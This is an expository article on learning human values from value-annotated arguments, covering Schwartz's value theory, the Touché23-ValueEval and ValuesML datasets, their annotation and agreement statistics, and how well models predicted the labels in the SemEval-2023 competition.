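# What Value-Annotated Arguments Can and Cannot Teach Language Models about Human Values

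## Values, arguments and the idea of learning one from the other

Value learning means building an AI system that infers from data what people value, so that it can act on it. In most work in the field, the system observes what people choose and infers what they wanted. A smaller body of work starts from text. In 2022, a group of computational linguists around the Bauhaus-Universität Weimar published 5,270 short written arguments, each labelled with the human values it appeals to, such as privacy or a safe country. In 2023 they enlarged the collection to 9,324, and 39 teams entered a competition to predict the labels automatically. If such predictions are good enough, anyone with a large stock of text could find out which values people appeal to in a dispute. Working out from this what people actually value is harder, and how far one can get depends on what a value is, what a label means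 and how one scores a prediction.

### Why look for values in arguments

The usual reason for learning values instead of programming them is that people are bad at writing them down. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) supports this with a survey of the psychological literature. It also compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language had overtaken rule-based programs. Learning might likewise work better than rules for values. The book also describes a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning human values takes powerful AI, and powerful AI should already have those values.

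The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that a person acts more or less effectively to get what they want, and searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses human demonstrations, but gives each value its own component in a vector of rewards.

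However, behaviour often doesn't settle what a person values. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Many values also never show in behaviour. Most people value not having a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, but have never had to act on that. The example most relevant to arguments, from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A system given only her choice may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. She actually values it because she expects it to prevent flu, but a utility function can't represent that reason because it only ranks outcomes. A system given her reason could predict her attitude to outcomes she has never faced.

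De Font-Reaulx's remedy is a probabilistic model of how a person's beliefs and values are connected, and he does not propose arguments as data. But people write down their reasons when they argue. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) starts from a similar idea, that we can find the root of a disagreement by repeatedly asking people why they find something desirable, and that the accepted answers are values. Learning about values from labelled examples was not new, as *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) had already replaced inverse reinforcement learning with supervised deep learning. Arguments are also easy to find in large numbers. One source for the labelled collection described in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) holds 30,497 arguments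 on 71 controversial topics. Another, a European Union consultation platform, yielded more than 20,000 comments on some 4,200 proposals.

### Schwartz's definition and his circle

The labels go back to the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. According to Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, researchers broadly agree on five features. A value

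1. is a belief,
2. concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving,
3. reaches beyond specific situations,
4. guides how people select or evaluate behaviour, people and events, and
5. has a place in an order of importance relative to other values, so that a person's values form a system of priorities.

Security and independence meet these conditions, but thirst, which is a need, and a preference for blue ties do not. Schwartz adds that values serve as standards for "judging and justifying action". Because people use values to justify actions, arguments are a plausible place to look for them. A later restatement by Schwartz (2022) lists six features, including that values become infused with feeling when activated. The argument labels do not record this feeling.

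Schwartz derives ten types of value from three requirements that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival of groups. He arranges them in a circle according to whether people can pursue them together. The order is power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity (with tradition just outside it), security, and back to power. Neighbouring types share a motive. Benevolence and conformity, for instance, both call for behaviour that one's close group approves of. Opposite types tend to conflict, as when seeking personal success gets in the way of helping others or accepting inherited customs hinders the search for novelty.

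Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

Schwartz's evidence comes from 25,863 people in 44 countries, with most of the samples made up of schoolteachers or university students. They rated 56 values as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The theory therefore rests on people's reports about themselves, which are a different kind of data from a stranger's reading of a sentence. Schwartz also says that the borders between types are a convenience, because the circle is a continuum and values from adjacent types may intermix in the data.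 People who label texts with these types will probably have trouble at the same borders.

### From ten types to 54 values

Kiesel and colleagues built their list on a 2012 refinement of the theory, which has 19 categories. They compared it with a sample of their arguments and three other widely used value lists, and added nine values that seemed missing, which are marked with asterisks. The final list has 54 values in 20 categories. Each value's name begins with "be" for a way of behaving or "have" for an end state, so that it fits into the sentence "it is good to ...".

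| Value category | Values in it |
|---|---|
| Self-direction: thought | be creative, be curious, have freedom of thought |
| Self-direction: action | be choosing own goals, be independent, have freedom of action, have privacy* |
| Stimulation | have an exciting life, have a varied life, be daring |
| Hedonism | have pleasure |
| Achievement | be ambitious, have success, be capable, be intellectual*, be courageous* |
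| Power: dominance | have influence, have the right to command |
| Power: resources | have wealth |
| Face | have social recognition, have a good reputation |
| Security: personal | have a sense of belonging, have good health, have no debts, be neat and tidy, have a comfortable life* |
| Security: societal | have a safe country, have a stable society |
| Tradition | be respecting traditions, be holding religious faith |
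| Conformity: rules | be compliant, be self-disciplined, be behaving properly* |
| Conformity: interpersonal | be polite, be honoring elders |
| Humility | be humble, have life accepted as is |
| Benevolence: caring | be helpful, be honest, be forgiving, have the own family secured*, be loving* |
| Benevolence: dependability | be responsible, have loyalty towards friends |
| Universalism: concern | have equality, be just, have a world at peace |
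| Universalism: nature | be protecting the environment, have harmony with nature, have a world of beauty |
| Universalism: tolerance | be broadminded, have the wisdom to accept others |
| Universalism: objectivity | be logical*, have an objective view* |

Only the last is a new category. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *SemEval-2023 Task 4*, their account of the competition, that Schwartz left it out on purpose because he found that truth-seeking correlated with categories on all sides of the circle. The addition makes sense for a corpus of arguments, since people appeal to logic and evidence when they argue. But it means that the 20 categories are not simply Schwartz's theory applied to text.

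### One argument taken apart

In these corpora, an argument consists of a premise, a conclusion, and a stance that marks whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023) gives an example from the collection in which the conclusion is "We should ban whaling" and the premise is that many cultures include whaling. The stance is "against" because the premise is a reason not to ban whaling. The argument has two labels, "Tradition" and "Conformity: interpersonal".

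The labels apply to the premise, which contains the ethical reasoning. The premise doesn't use the word "tradition", so the reader has to supply the value. Schwartz's five features show how much the reader supplies. To follow the argument, the reader has to recognise the belief (feature 1) that keeping up customs is desirable (2), and desirable in general, beyond whaling (3). To let that belief count against the ban (4), the reader also has to rank custom above whatever the ban would protect (5).

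"Conformity: interpersonal" is harder to explain. The category covers the idea that it is good to avoid upsetting or harming others, and it includes politeness and honouring elders. A ban might offend the communities that hunt whales, or break with what their elders did, but neither point appears in the premise. The label makes sense because annotators had to decide whether someone *might* offer the value as a justification.

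Schroter and colleagues set a second argument beside this one, that we should ban whaling because it is wiping out species for little in return. They read it as an appeal to "Universalism: nature". In Schwartz's theory, tradition and conformity share a single motive, the subordination of the self to what society expects, so it is unsurprising that one premise has both labels. Universalism lies at one end of the self-transcendence axis, while tradition and conformity lie at one end of the other axis, so universalism is not the opposite of either. The two sides clash over whaling because, in this case, protecting a species and keeping a custom call for different laws. Schwartz's circle describes which motives tend to conflict across a life, but it does not predict which values will conflict over a particular policy.

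### Four questions about the same argument

It is easy to slide from one claim about values to a stronger one. With the whaling argument in hand, one can ask:

- Which values does the argument invoke?
- Which values does its author hold?
- How does the author rank those values?
- Which values ought a system to act on?

An invoked value is one used as a justification in an argument, whoever wrote it. The labels record invoked values. Kiesel and colleagues (2022) word this a little loosely. They attribute values to persons and say that they target the "personal values behind arguments", but then explain these as the values that the arguments resort to.

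A held value is one that a person gives weight to in judgement and choice, and it can differ from the values the person expresses in writing. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report that, for the largest source in the corpus, crowdworkers were asked to write one argument for and one against a given topic. A worker assigned whaling would have had to defend it and attack it within minutes. That worker may well hold both of the values invoked, or neither, and readers cannot tell which from the labels. The same problem arises outside paid work, because people choose their reasons with an audience in mind. Someone whose only interest in whaling is the income might cite culture because they expect that reason to persuade others.

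A value priority is the importance that a person gives one value relative to another. Two people can both care about privacy and national security but disagree about a surveillance law because they rank the two differently. Kiesel and colleagues adopt Schwartz's definition of values, whose fifth feature is that values are ordered by importance. Their labels are yes-or-no marks that don't record this order, and in 2022 they left ranking the annotated values to later work. The opponent of the whaling ban may care a great deal about endangered species but slightly more about custom. Their argument would still get the same label, "Tradition", if they did not care about the species at all.

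Even a complete and accurate ranking would leave open what a system should do with it. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of a man who values smoking only because he wrongly believes it is nearly harmless. An AI would have to either help him smoke or serve the wish he would have if he knew better, and the ranking does not determine which it should do. The person who wrote the whaling argument might likewise oppose the ban in the false belief that no species is in danger. More data about what people want would not settle which of their wants should count.

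### How to score a prediction

Predicting the labels is a multi-label classification task. Any number of labels can apply to one argument, and a program makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the 20 value categories. Suppose that a program answers yes to "Tradition" and "Universalism: nature" for the whaling argument. "Tradition" is then a true positive (TP), "Universalism: nature" a false positive (FP), and the missed "Conformity: interpersonal" a false negative (FN). The other 17 decisions are correct refusals. The evaluation adds up these counts over all test arguments, separately for each category, and computes

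$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of the program's yes answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true labels that the program finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is.

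Macro F1 gives every category equal weight, however rare it is. Two formulas go by this name. One computes F1 for each category and averages the results, while the other averages precision and recall across categories and then takes their harmonic mean. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. The 2023 competition used the harmonic mean of the averages, while the 2022 paper describes its score as the mean of the F1 scores for each category, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

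A trivial classifier shows what the numbers mean. The 1-baseline answers yes to everything: for the whaling argument it assigns all 20 categories, of which 2 are right. It never misses a label, so its recall is 1. Its precision for a category is simply the share of arguments that carry that label. On the main test set of the competition this share averages about 0.15, or roughly three categories per argument, which gives

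$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.15 \times 1}{0.15 + 1} = \frac{0.30}{1.15} \approx 0.26.$$

That matches the competition's official figure. Averaging the baseline's 20 individual F1 scores instead gives 0.25, so the choice of formula hardly matters here. Answering no to everything would be correct in about 85% of decisions without finding any values, so plain accuracy is a poor measure for this task.

A program that ignores the text can therefore score 0.26. This baseline varies widely by category. The 1-baseline scores 0.54 on "Universalism: concern", which applies to more than a third of the test arguments, and 0.03 on "Hedonism", which applies to between 1% and 2%. An F1 of 0.50 would therefore be slightly below the baseline for "Universalism: concern" but far above it for "Hedonism".

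## How annotators decide which values an argument invokes

These scores measure how closely a program's answers match labels that people produced, so they are only as informative as the labels are. The labels come from two collections, Webis-ArgValues-22 from 2022 and its expanded 2023 version, Touché23-ValueEval. For the second collection, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept most of the earlier arguments, reused the question and interface, and rehired 13 of the 27 original annotators.

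### Where the arguments come from

Most of the arguments in both collections come from IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs, an older dataset of arguments that crowdworkers wrote for and against 71 set topics. Crowdworkers also rated whether someone preparing a speech on the topic would be likely to use each argument as it stood. Kiesel and colleagues took 5,020 arguments that at least half of the raters had approved and rephrased the topics as conclusions. These short arguments make up 95% of the 2022 collection.

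Existing argument datasets were almost all Western, so Kiesel and colleagues collected another 250 arguments from sources that students from the places concerned had recommended as authentic. They took 50 from editorials on a pan-African news site, 100 from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, and 100 from an Indian blog that prepares readers for group discussions. The African editorials mostly left their conclusions implicit, so the researchers had to piece them together from several sentences.

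The 2023 collection has six sources. The 50 African arguments are no longer among them.

| Source | Arguments | Who wrote the original | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | 7,368 | Crowdworkers, for and against set topics | Corrected encoding errors, turned topics into conclusions |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | 1,098 | Users of an EU consultation platform | Took conclusions from proposals and premises from comments, in English only |
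| Group Discussion Ideas | 399 | A team of bloggers, listing pros and cons of topics in Indian news | Reworded and shortened where necessary |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 279 | Islamic sermons, letters and sayings | Extracted or distilled premises, wrote conclusions, translated |
| Zhihu | 100 | Users of the site | Rephrased key points, translated |
| The New York Times | 80 | Writers of 12 editorials on the pandemic | Selected especially clear arguments |

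The researchers wrote some of the labeled text themselves. They took 302 premises from the Nahj al-Balagha, copying 181 word for word and distilling 121 from longer passages. They then wrote the conclusions and, for balance, reworded a few statements to oppose them.

The choice of sources also affects which values look common. "Have good health" applies to 27.5% of the New York Times arguments but 12.4% of the whole collection, presumably because the editorials are about a pandemic. Another contrast, which Mirzakhmedova and colleagues point to in the European material, is probably due to a misprint. They report that "be just" applies to 23% of those arguments and "have equality" to only 1.9%, but their overall rate for "have equality" (16.7%) requires a European share of about 19%.

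### The question and what a yes means

The annotators worked on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They were first asked to imagine someone arguing for or against the conclusion by stating the premise. They then saw one value at a time, with the question "If asked 'Why is that good?', might this be their justification?" and a candidate answer below it, for instance that it is good to have privacy. Three annotators per argument each answered this question for all 54 values, which makes 162 answers per argument and about 850,000 for the 2022 collection. The arguments added in 2023 required another 774,360.

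For the whaling argument in the previous section, a yes to "be respecting traditions" means that one annotator thought a person who gave this premise might defend it by saying that it is good to respect traditions. That person is imaginary, so the answer doesn't describe whoever wrote the premise. Annotators judge only what the justification *might* be, so a yes means that the justification is plausible. It doesn't measure how strongly the argument relies on the value or how the value ranks against others.

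A no is harder to interpret. According to the instructions, one to five values are typical for an argument, and annotators should avoid choosing more than ten. Someone who took "might" literally could probably find a dozen values behind many political arguments, but this guidance encourages choosing only some of them. Some noes will therefore mean that a value is implausible, and others only that it is less obvious than the values chosen.

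The question also leaves out values that an argument gives up. In an example from Kiesel and colleagues, someone argues that social media is good for us because it makes life easier, even though it might make people less polite. A reader who agrees has to put a comfortable life above politeness. But politeness is not the speaker's justification, so annotators should answer no for it. The resulting label would be "have a comfortable life", which omits the text's evidence that one value was put above another.

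Annotators took 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument on average, or about three seconds per question, including the time to read the argument. Keyboard shortcuts sped up the work, as did showing each annotator the values in a random order that then stayed the same so they could learn it. Kiesel and colleagues admitted only workers who were in the United States and had at least 100 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate. They began with small batches, rejected 154 submissions (5%) from people who had ignored the instructions, and then chose the 27 annotators who labelled most of the arguments.

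### From three answers to one label

Three annotators often give different answers, which have to be combined into one. Kiesel and colleagues did this with MACE, a statistical model that Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013. Unlike a majority vote, MACE gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable.

MACE assumes that every question has one true answer. Each annotator either gives that answer, with a probability called their competence, or guesses according to their own habits, such as nearly always choosing no. Both the true answers and the competences are unknown, so the program starts from rough estimates of competence and uses them to calculate how likely each answer is to be true. It then re-estimates each annotator's competence from how well their answers match the likely ones, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

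Here is a made-up example. Anna has a competence of 0.9, while Ben and Carl have 0.3 each, and all three say yes half of the time when they guess. Anna says yes to "have privacy", and Ben and Carl say no. If the true answer is yes, Anna says yes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and Ben and Carl each say no with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the true answer is no, the corresponding probabilities are 0.05 and 0.65. With yes and no equally likely to begin with, the odds are

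$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \left(\frac{0.35}{0.65}\right)^2 \approx 5.5,$$

or a probability of about 85% for yes. A majority vote would have given no. Kiesel and colleagues applied MACE to each value separately, so the same annotator can count heavily for health and lightly for humility.

Both teams then corrected some of the results by hand. In 2022, the researchers kept only the five to seven most prevalent values for each of the 48 arguments to which MACE had assigned more than ten. In 2023, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues concentrated on arguments from the New York Times and the Nahj al-Balagha, and on those where MACE's confidence was low. One team member, an expert on human values, reviewed 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers had disagreed. These were about 15% of the new arguments, so a sizeable part of the collection depends on one person's judgement.

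Eighteen arguments ended up with no value labels. Most of them state facts about the pandemic, so the lack of labels makes sense. But one, from the Nahj al-Balagha, urges people to be friendly and kind to everyone, and it's hard to see why "be loving" does not apply.

The last step turns values into value categories. An argument gets a category if it has at least one of that category's values, which can change what the label seems to mean. For example, one argument supports an austerity regime because it would reduce the country's deficit. Its values are "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible". Since "have no debts" belongs to "Security: personal", an argument about public finances gets a category that seems to concern private life. Higher levels of the taxonomy are even less informative. Kiesel and colleagues also grouped the values by personal or social focus, and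 found that most arguments have both.

### How far annotators agree

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect if the same answers were shuffled at random.

Suppose that three annotators judge ten arguments for one value. They all say no to six arguments and all say yes to one. On the remaining three, one annotator says yes and two say no. Each argument allows three comparisons between annotators, which makes 30 in total. Each of the three split arguments contains two disagreements, so $D_o$ = 6/30 = 0.20. The pool of 30 answers has 6 yeses and 24 noes, and the chance that two answers drawn from it differ is

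$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 6 \times 24}{30 \times 29} \approx 0.33.$$

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.33, or about 0.40. The annotators agree in 80% of comparisons, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance when most answers are no.

This is close to the real figures. Kiesel and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.49 across the values in 2022, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report 0.41 for the 4,780 arguments annotated later. Both are well below the thresholds Krippendorff advised, which were at least 0.8 for relying on data and 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions. The final labels are probably better than the figures suggest, because alpha measures agreement between individual annotators, while each label combines the judgments of three.

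The drop in agreement from 0.49 to 0.41 could come from the new annotators or from the harder texts. The one overall figure for the new arguments isn't enough to distinguish between these causes. About 3,000 of the new arguments came from the same IBM dataset as before, so unfamiliar sources can explain the whole drop only if agreement on their arguments was very low.

### Errors or different readings

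The disagreement can be read as error, and Kiesel and colleagues lean towards this reading. They found that most of it arose from the difficulty of annotating 54 values at once, with annotators sometimes confusing values despite the descriptions. They suggest training future annotators on the arguments that caused the most disagreement. The three seconds spent on each question fit this explanation, as does Schwartz's point that neighbouring values blend into each other. If so, MACE and the expert review remove noise, and the final label is closer to the truth than any single annotator's answer.

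Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, argue that some of the disagreement reflects real differences in interpretation. Their example, taken from the annotations, is the argument that a multi-party system would bring many fresh ideas to the forefront. One annotator connected it to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal opportunity. Another chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because such a system deals with problems more effectively. Neither seems to have made a mistake. If this is common, combining the answers into one label hides that the argument appeals to different values for different readers. MACE makes this worse because it treats an annotator who consistently reads arguments differently from the others like one who guesses.

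To study disagreement among annotators, Homayounirad and colleagues went back to the individual answers. They kept eight frequently used value categories and the four annotators, out of 39, whose work overlapped most. They called an argument subjective for a category if at least one annotator differed from the rest, and tried to predict subjectivity from the text in two ways. The indirect method predicts each annotator's answer and flags the argument if the predictions differ. The direct method trains a model on whether the annotators disagreed, but not on who gave which answer. The direct method reached an average F1 of 0.70 with BERT, a small and fairly old language model, and 0.80 with Llama 3.1 8B, a larger one. The best indirect version scored 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing.

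The comparison between the two methods is probably unfair. A random guesser's precision equals the share of positive cases, and here it averages 0.53, which suggests that the test had about as many disputed cases as undisputed ones. The researchers had balanced the data for the direct method by adding paraphrases of the rarer examples, which they could not do for the indirect method. If the indirect method had to find rarer cases, its low score is weak evidence about whether individual annotators read in stable ways.

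The direct result is more useful, because no model could predict disagreement from the text if it came only from random lapses of attention. Something about certain arguments makes annotators disagree. But an argument can divide readers because it supports two interpretations or because it is badly written, and a model could learn to spot either. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that subjectivity in their data can be confounded with noise. They point to earlier studies that let crowdworkers discuss their answers, or that checked whether the annotators' explanations were valid. Asking the same annotators again after a few weeks would also help, since real differences in interpretation should remain after most slips have disappeared.

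They also suggest that annotators disagree more about achievement because it is tied to personal goals, while universalism rests on more widely shared principles. Their agreement figures give this little support, since agreement corrected for chance is only "fair" for both achievement and "Universalism: concern".

Some of the disagreement may also come from the wording of the question, which asks what values someone *might* appeal to. An annotator who thought of both readings of the multi-party argument could have said yes to both equality and achievement. Two people can understand an argument in the same way and still answer differently, because one searches harder for possible justifications or accepts less likely ones. Training could reduce this kind of disagreement without requiring anyone to change their interpretation.

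### American annotators and translated texts

All of the annotators had a Western background, and both teams warn that such annotators may misinterpret the values implied in texts from other cultures. The teams also collected no personal information about the annotators, so nobody can use these data to check whether, for example, religious and secular annotators read the same argument differently.

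Translation also makes values harder to identify. American annotators labelled arguments from Zhihu using machine translations into English that the researchers had corrected. Some arguments needed a note explaining terms such as the "996 overtime system", a working week of twelve-hour days from Monday to Saturday. For the Nahj al-Balagha, the researchers worked from Farsi versions of the Arabic original, and native Farsi speakers checked a machine translation into English. An annotator who misses a value in such a text may have misread the culture, or the value may have been lost in translation.

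The non-American share is also small. It rose from 5% in 2022 to 20% in 2023, but more than half of that 20% comes from the European consultation. Sources from outside the United States and Europe contribute 778 arguments, or about 8% of the collection. In the three non-American parts of the 2022 collection, about 28% of the values had no arguments. The researchers say these parts do not represent the cultures they come from and were included to test how well classifiers work on different sources.

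### Trained annotators and political texts

A later project used different annotators and texts. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages, with 74,231 sentences. Almost nine in ten of the texts are news articles, according to *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the work, and the 2024 competition ValueEval'24 used the collection.

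The 66 annotators were researchers with experience in studying values, and each worked in a language they knew well. A group of 21 curators resolved disagreements. The annotators followed the European Commission's guidelines, *Values in News and Political Manifestos*, and marked the stretch of text that expressed a value. They chose from Schwartz's 19 refined values, without the extra category for objectivity that the argument collections have. They also decided whether the text presents the value as (partially) "attained" or (partially) "constrained", or leaves this unclear.

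Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overview of Touché 2024* that "attained" covers what should be attained as well as what already is. Yeste and Rosso report an example from the guidelines in which a sentence saying that we need to do more to protect the environment is labelled "Universalism: nature", attained, because it calls for action in favour of the value, even though it implies that the environment is not yet safe. "Constrained" applies when something thwarts a value. A text that presents a policy as a threat to people's safety would get "Security", constrained, while one that presents the same policy as a way of ensuring freedom and democracy would get universalism, attained.

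The argument collections have no such distinction and hardly need one, because the annotators only looked for things that a speaker might call good. In news, a sentence can refer to a value without anyone appealing to it. A report that a bomb has damaged a hospital concerns security, but it doesn't use security to justify anything. The new labels therefore record more than invoked values. In their 2024 overview, Kiesel and colleagues hope that analysing such texts will reveal which values the writers consider most important. The labels alone don't show this, because a journalist who covers a war will often refer to security, whatever they care about most.

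Experts also disagreed. Before the curators stepped in, alpha was 0.546 overall, but ranged from 0.367 for German to 0.696 for Greek. For English it was 0.409, almost the same as the crowdworkers' 0.41. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the texts, the number of labels and the task differ. But Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a finding that experts typically agree only slightly more than non-experts, by about 0.10 to 0.11 on the same scale. They chose experts mainly because they expected experts' judgements to be closer to Schwartz's theory. Since trained specialists also disagree, the crowdworkers' haste and lack of training can explain only part of the disagreement about arguments.

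The share of sentences in which annotators found any value also varied by language, from about 30% in French and English to 86% in Hebrew. The Hebrew news and manifestos may express values more often, or the Hebrew team may have applied a lower threshold. Each language had its own team and its own texts, so the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Unlike in the argument collections, the ValuesML annotators read the texts in their original languages, and machine translation into English came afterwards. Yeste and Rosso calculate that only about 14% of the sentences in the English release were originally in English. Translation errors therefore could not affect the labels, but a program trained on the English release learns to match those labels mostly to sentences the annotators never saw.

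## How well models recover the labels

Annotators often disagree about which values an argument invokes, but their combined answers follow patterns that a program can learn. To predict the labels, researchers have mostly used language models, either fine-tuned on labelled examples or prompted for the labels directly. Most tests use whole arguments and the 20 value categories. Some later tests use single sentences from news articles and political manifestos, with Schwartz's 19 values. Scores on sentences are much lower, but the scores are not comparable because the texts, labels and annotators all differ.

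### The first experiment

In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 4,240 arguments from the IBM dataset and tested it on 503 others, whose conclusions did not appear in the training data. They compared it with the 1-baseline and with a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier. They ran the test at each level of their taxonomy, from single values up to two broad divisions of Schwartz's circle. These are the macro F1 scores:

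| Labels to predict | BERT | SVM | 1-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 single values | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 20 value categories | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 4 higher-order groups, such as openness to change | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Growth or self-protection | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Personal or social focus | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

On the single values, BERT's lead over the baseline is consistent and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). On the 20 categories, its lead of 0.06 could be due to chance (p = 0.117).

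The high scores at the bottom of the table are misleading, because broader labels raised the score without making the predictions more informative. Each of the four higher-order groups applies to 60% of the test arguments on average, and the labels in the last two rows apply to even more. A program that assigned every label to every argument would therefore usually be right. BERT's precision on the four groups was 0.65, barely above the 0.60 that such a program would get.

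On single values, BERT had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.19. Kiesel and colleagues thought the low recall might be acceptable for uses that don't need completeness, but called the precision "clearly too low for practical uses". BERT did much better than its average on some values. Its F1 for "Have good health" was 0.81, perhaps because arguments about health tend to mention illness or doctors.

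BERT scored 0.42 on the 20 categories after researchers retrained it on the larger 2023 collection. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues credit the additional training data. They say the new test was, if anything, slightly harder, because the 1-baseline's score fell a little. But the baseline's score depends only on how common the labels are. The values in the new test arguments could still be easier to recognise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

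### How the winning system works

The teams in the 2023 competition took code names from Wikipedia's list of ethicists. Schroter and colleagues won as "Adam Smith". Their system labels an argument in four steps:

1. It joins the premise, stance and conclusion into one line of text. The whaling argument becomes "whaling is part of a great number of cultures against We should ban whaling".
2. Each of 12 language models reads this line and produces 20 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category. A higher number means more confidence that the category applies.
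3. The system averages the 12 numbers for each category.
4. It assigns every category whose average is above 0.26.

Suppose the averages for the whaling argument were 0.70 for "Tradition", 0.31 for "Conformity: interpersonal" and 0.12 for "Universalism: nature". The system would assign the first two, which are the categories the annotators chose. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would miss the conformity label.

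The 12 models come from two base models, two rules for when to stop training, and three training runs for each combination. The base models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, are improved versions of BERT. Schroter and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to fill in hidden words in the IBM arguments, which needs no value labels. This slightly raised RoBERTa's validation score but lowered DeBERTa's, so they skipped this step for DeBERTa. They stopped training half of the models when their confidence scores were closest to the validation labels, and the other half when F1 peaked. For each of the three runs, they set aside a different 500 arguments for validation.

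The team chose the cut-off using 300 arguments that none of the models had trained on. They tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest F1.

The system scored 0.56 on the main test set, against 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for the 1-baseline. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues give its average precision as 0.51 and its recall as 0.62. At those rates, if 150 of 1,000 arguments invoked a category, the system would find 93 of the 150 and wrongly flag about 89 others. BERT, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.33, would find about 50 and wrongly flag about 34.

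When BERT assigned a label, it was right more often than the winner, but the winner scored higher because it found nearly twice as many of the labels. This is probably partly because the winner used better models, but its low cut-off may also have helped. If the BERT baseline used the usual cut-off of 0.5, a lower one would have raised its recall too.

Using 12 models turned out to be unnecessary. After the competition, Schroter and colleagues found that three DeBERTa models scored 0.57 on the same test and a single one scored 0.55. On their internal test, however, the 12 models had scored slightly higher than the three. Differences of about 0.01 are too small to rank these systems. Kiesel and colleagues report that the runner-up also reached 0.55 with a single, larger DeBERTa model.

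Simpler methods did much worse. One team scored 0.34 with logistic regression, which needs no language model, and another scored 0.01 with decision trees and SVMs.

### Why some values are easier to find

The average is 0.56, but scores differ greatly between categories. The table below gives F1 scores from the competition. The 1-baseline's score for a category depends only on the share of test arguments that invoke it, so that share can be calculated from the score. The last column gives the highest score any submission achieved in each category.

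| Value category | Share of arguments | 1-baseline | BERT | Adam Smith | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 9% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Security: personal | 34% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Universalism: concern | 37% | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction: action | 25% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 4% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
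| Security: societal | 25% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Achievement | 26% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Tradition | 10% | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Self-direction: thought | 9% | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Conformity: rules | 18% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Benevolence: caring | 21% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Universalism: objectivity | 30% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Power: resources | 6% | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
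| Power: dominance | 7% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 12% | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 10% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Stimulation | 5% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | 1–2% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Face | 6% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Humility | 5% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

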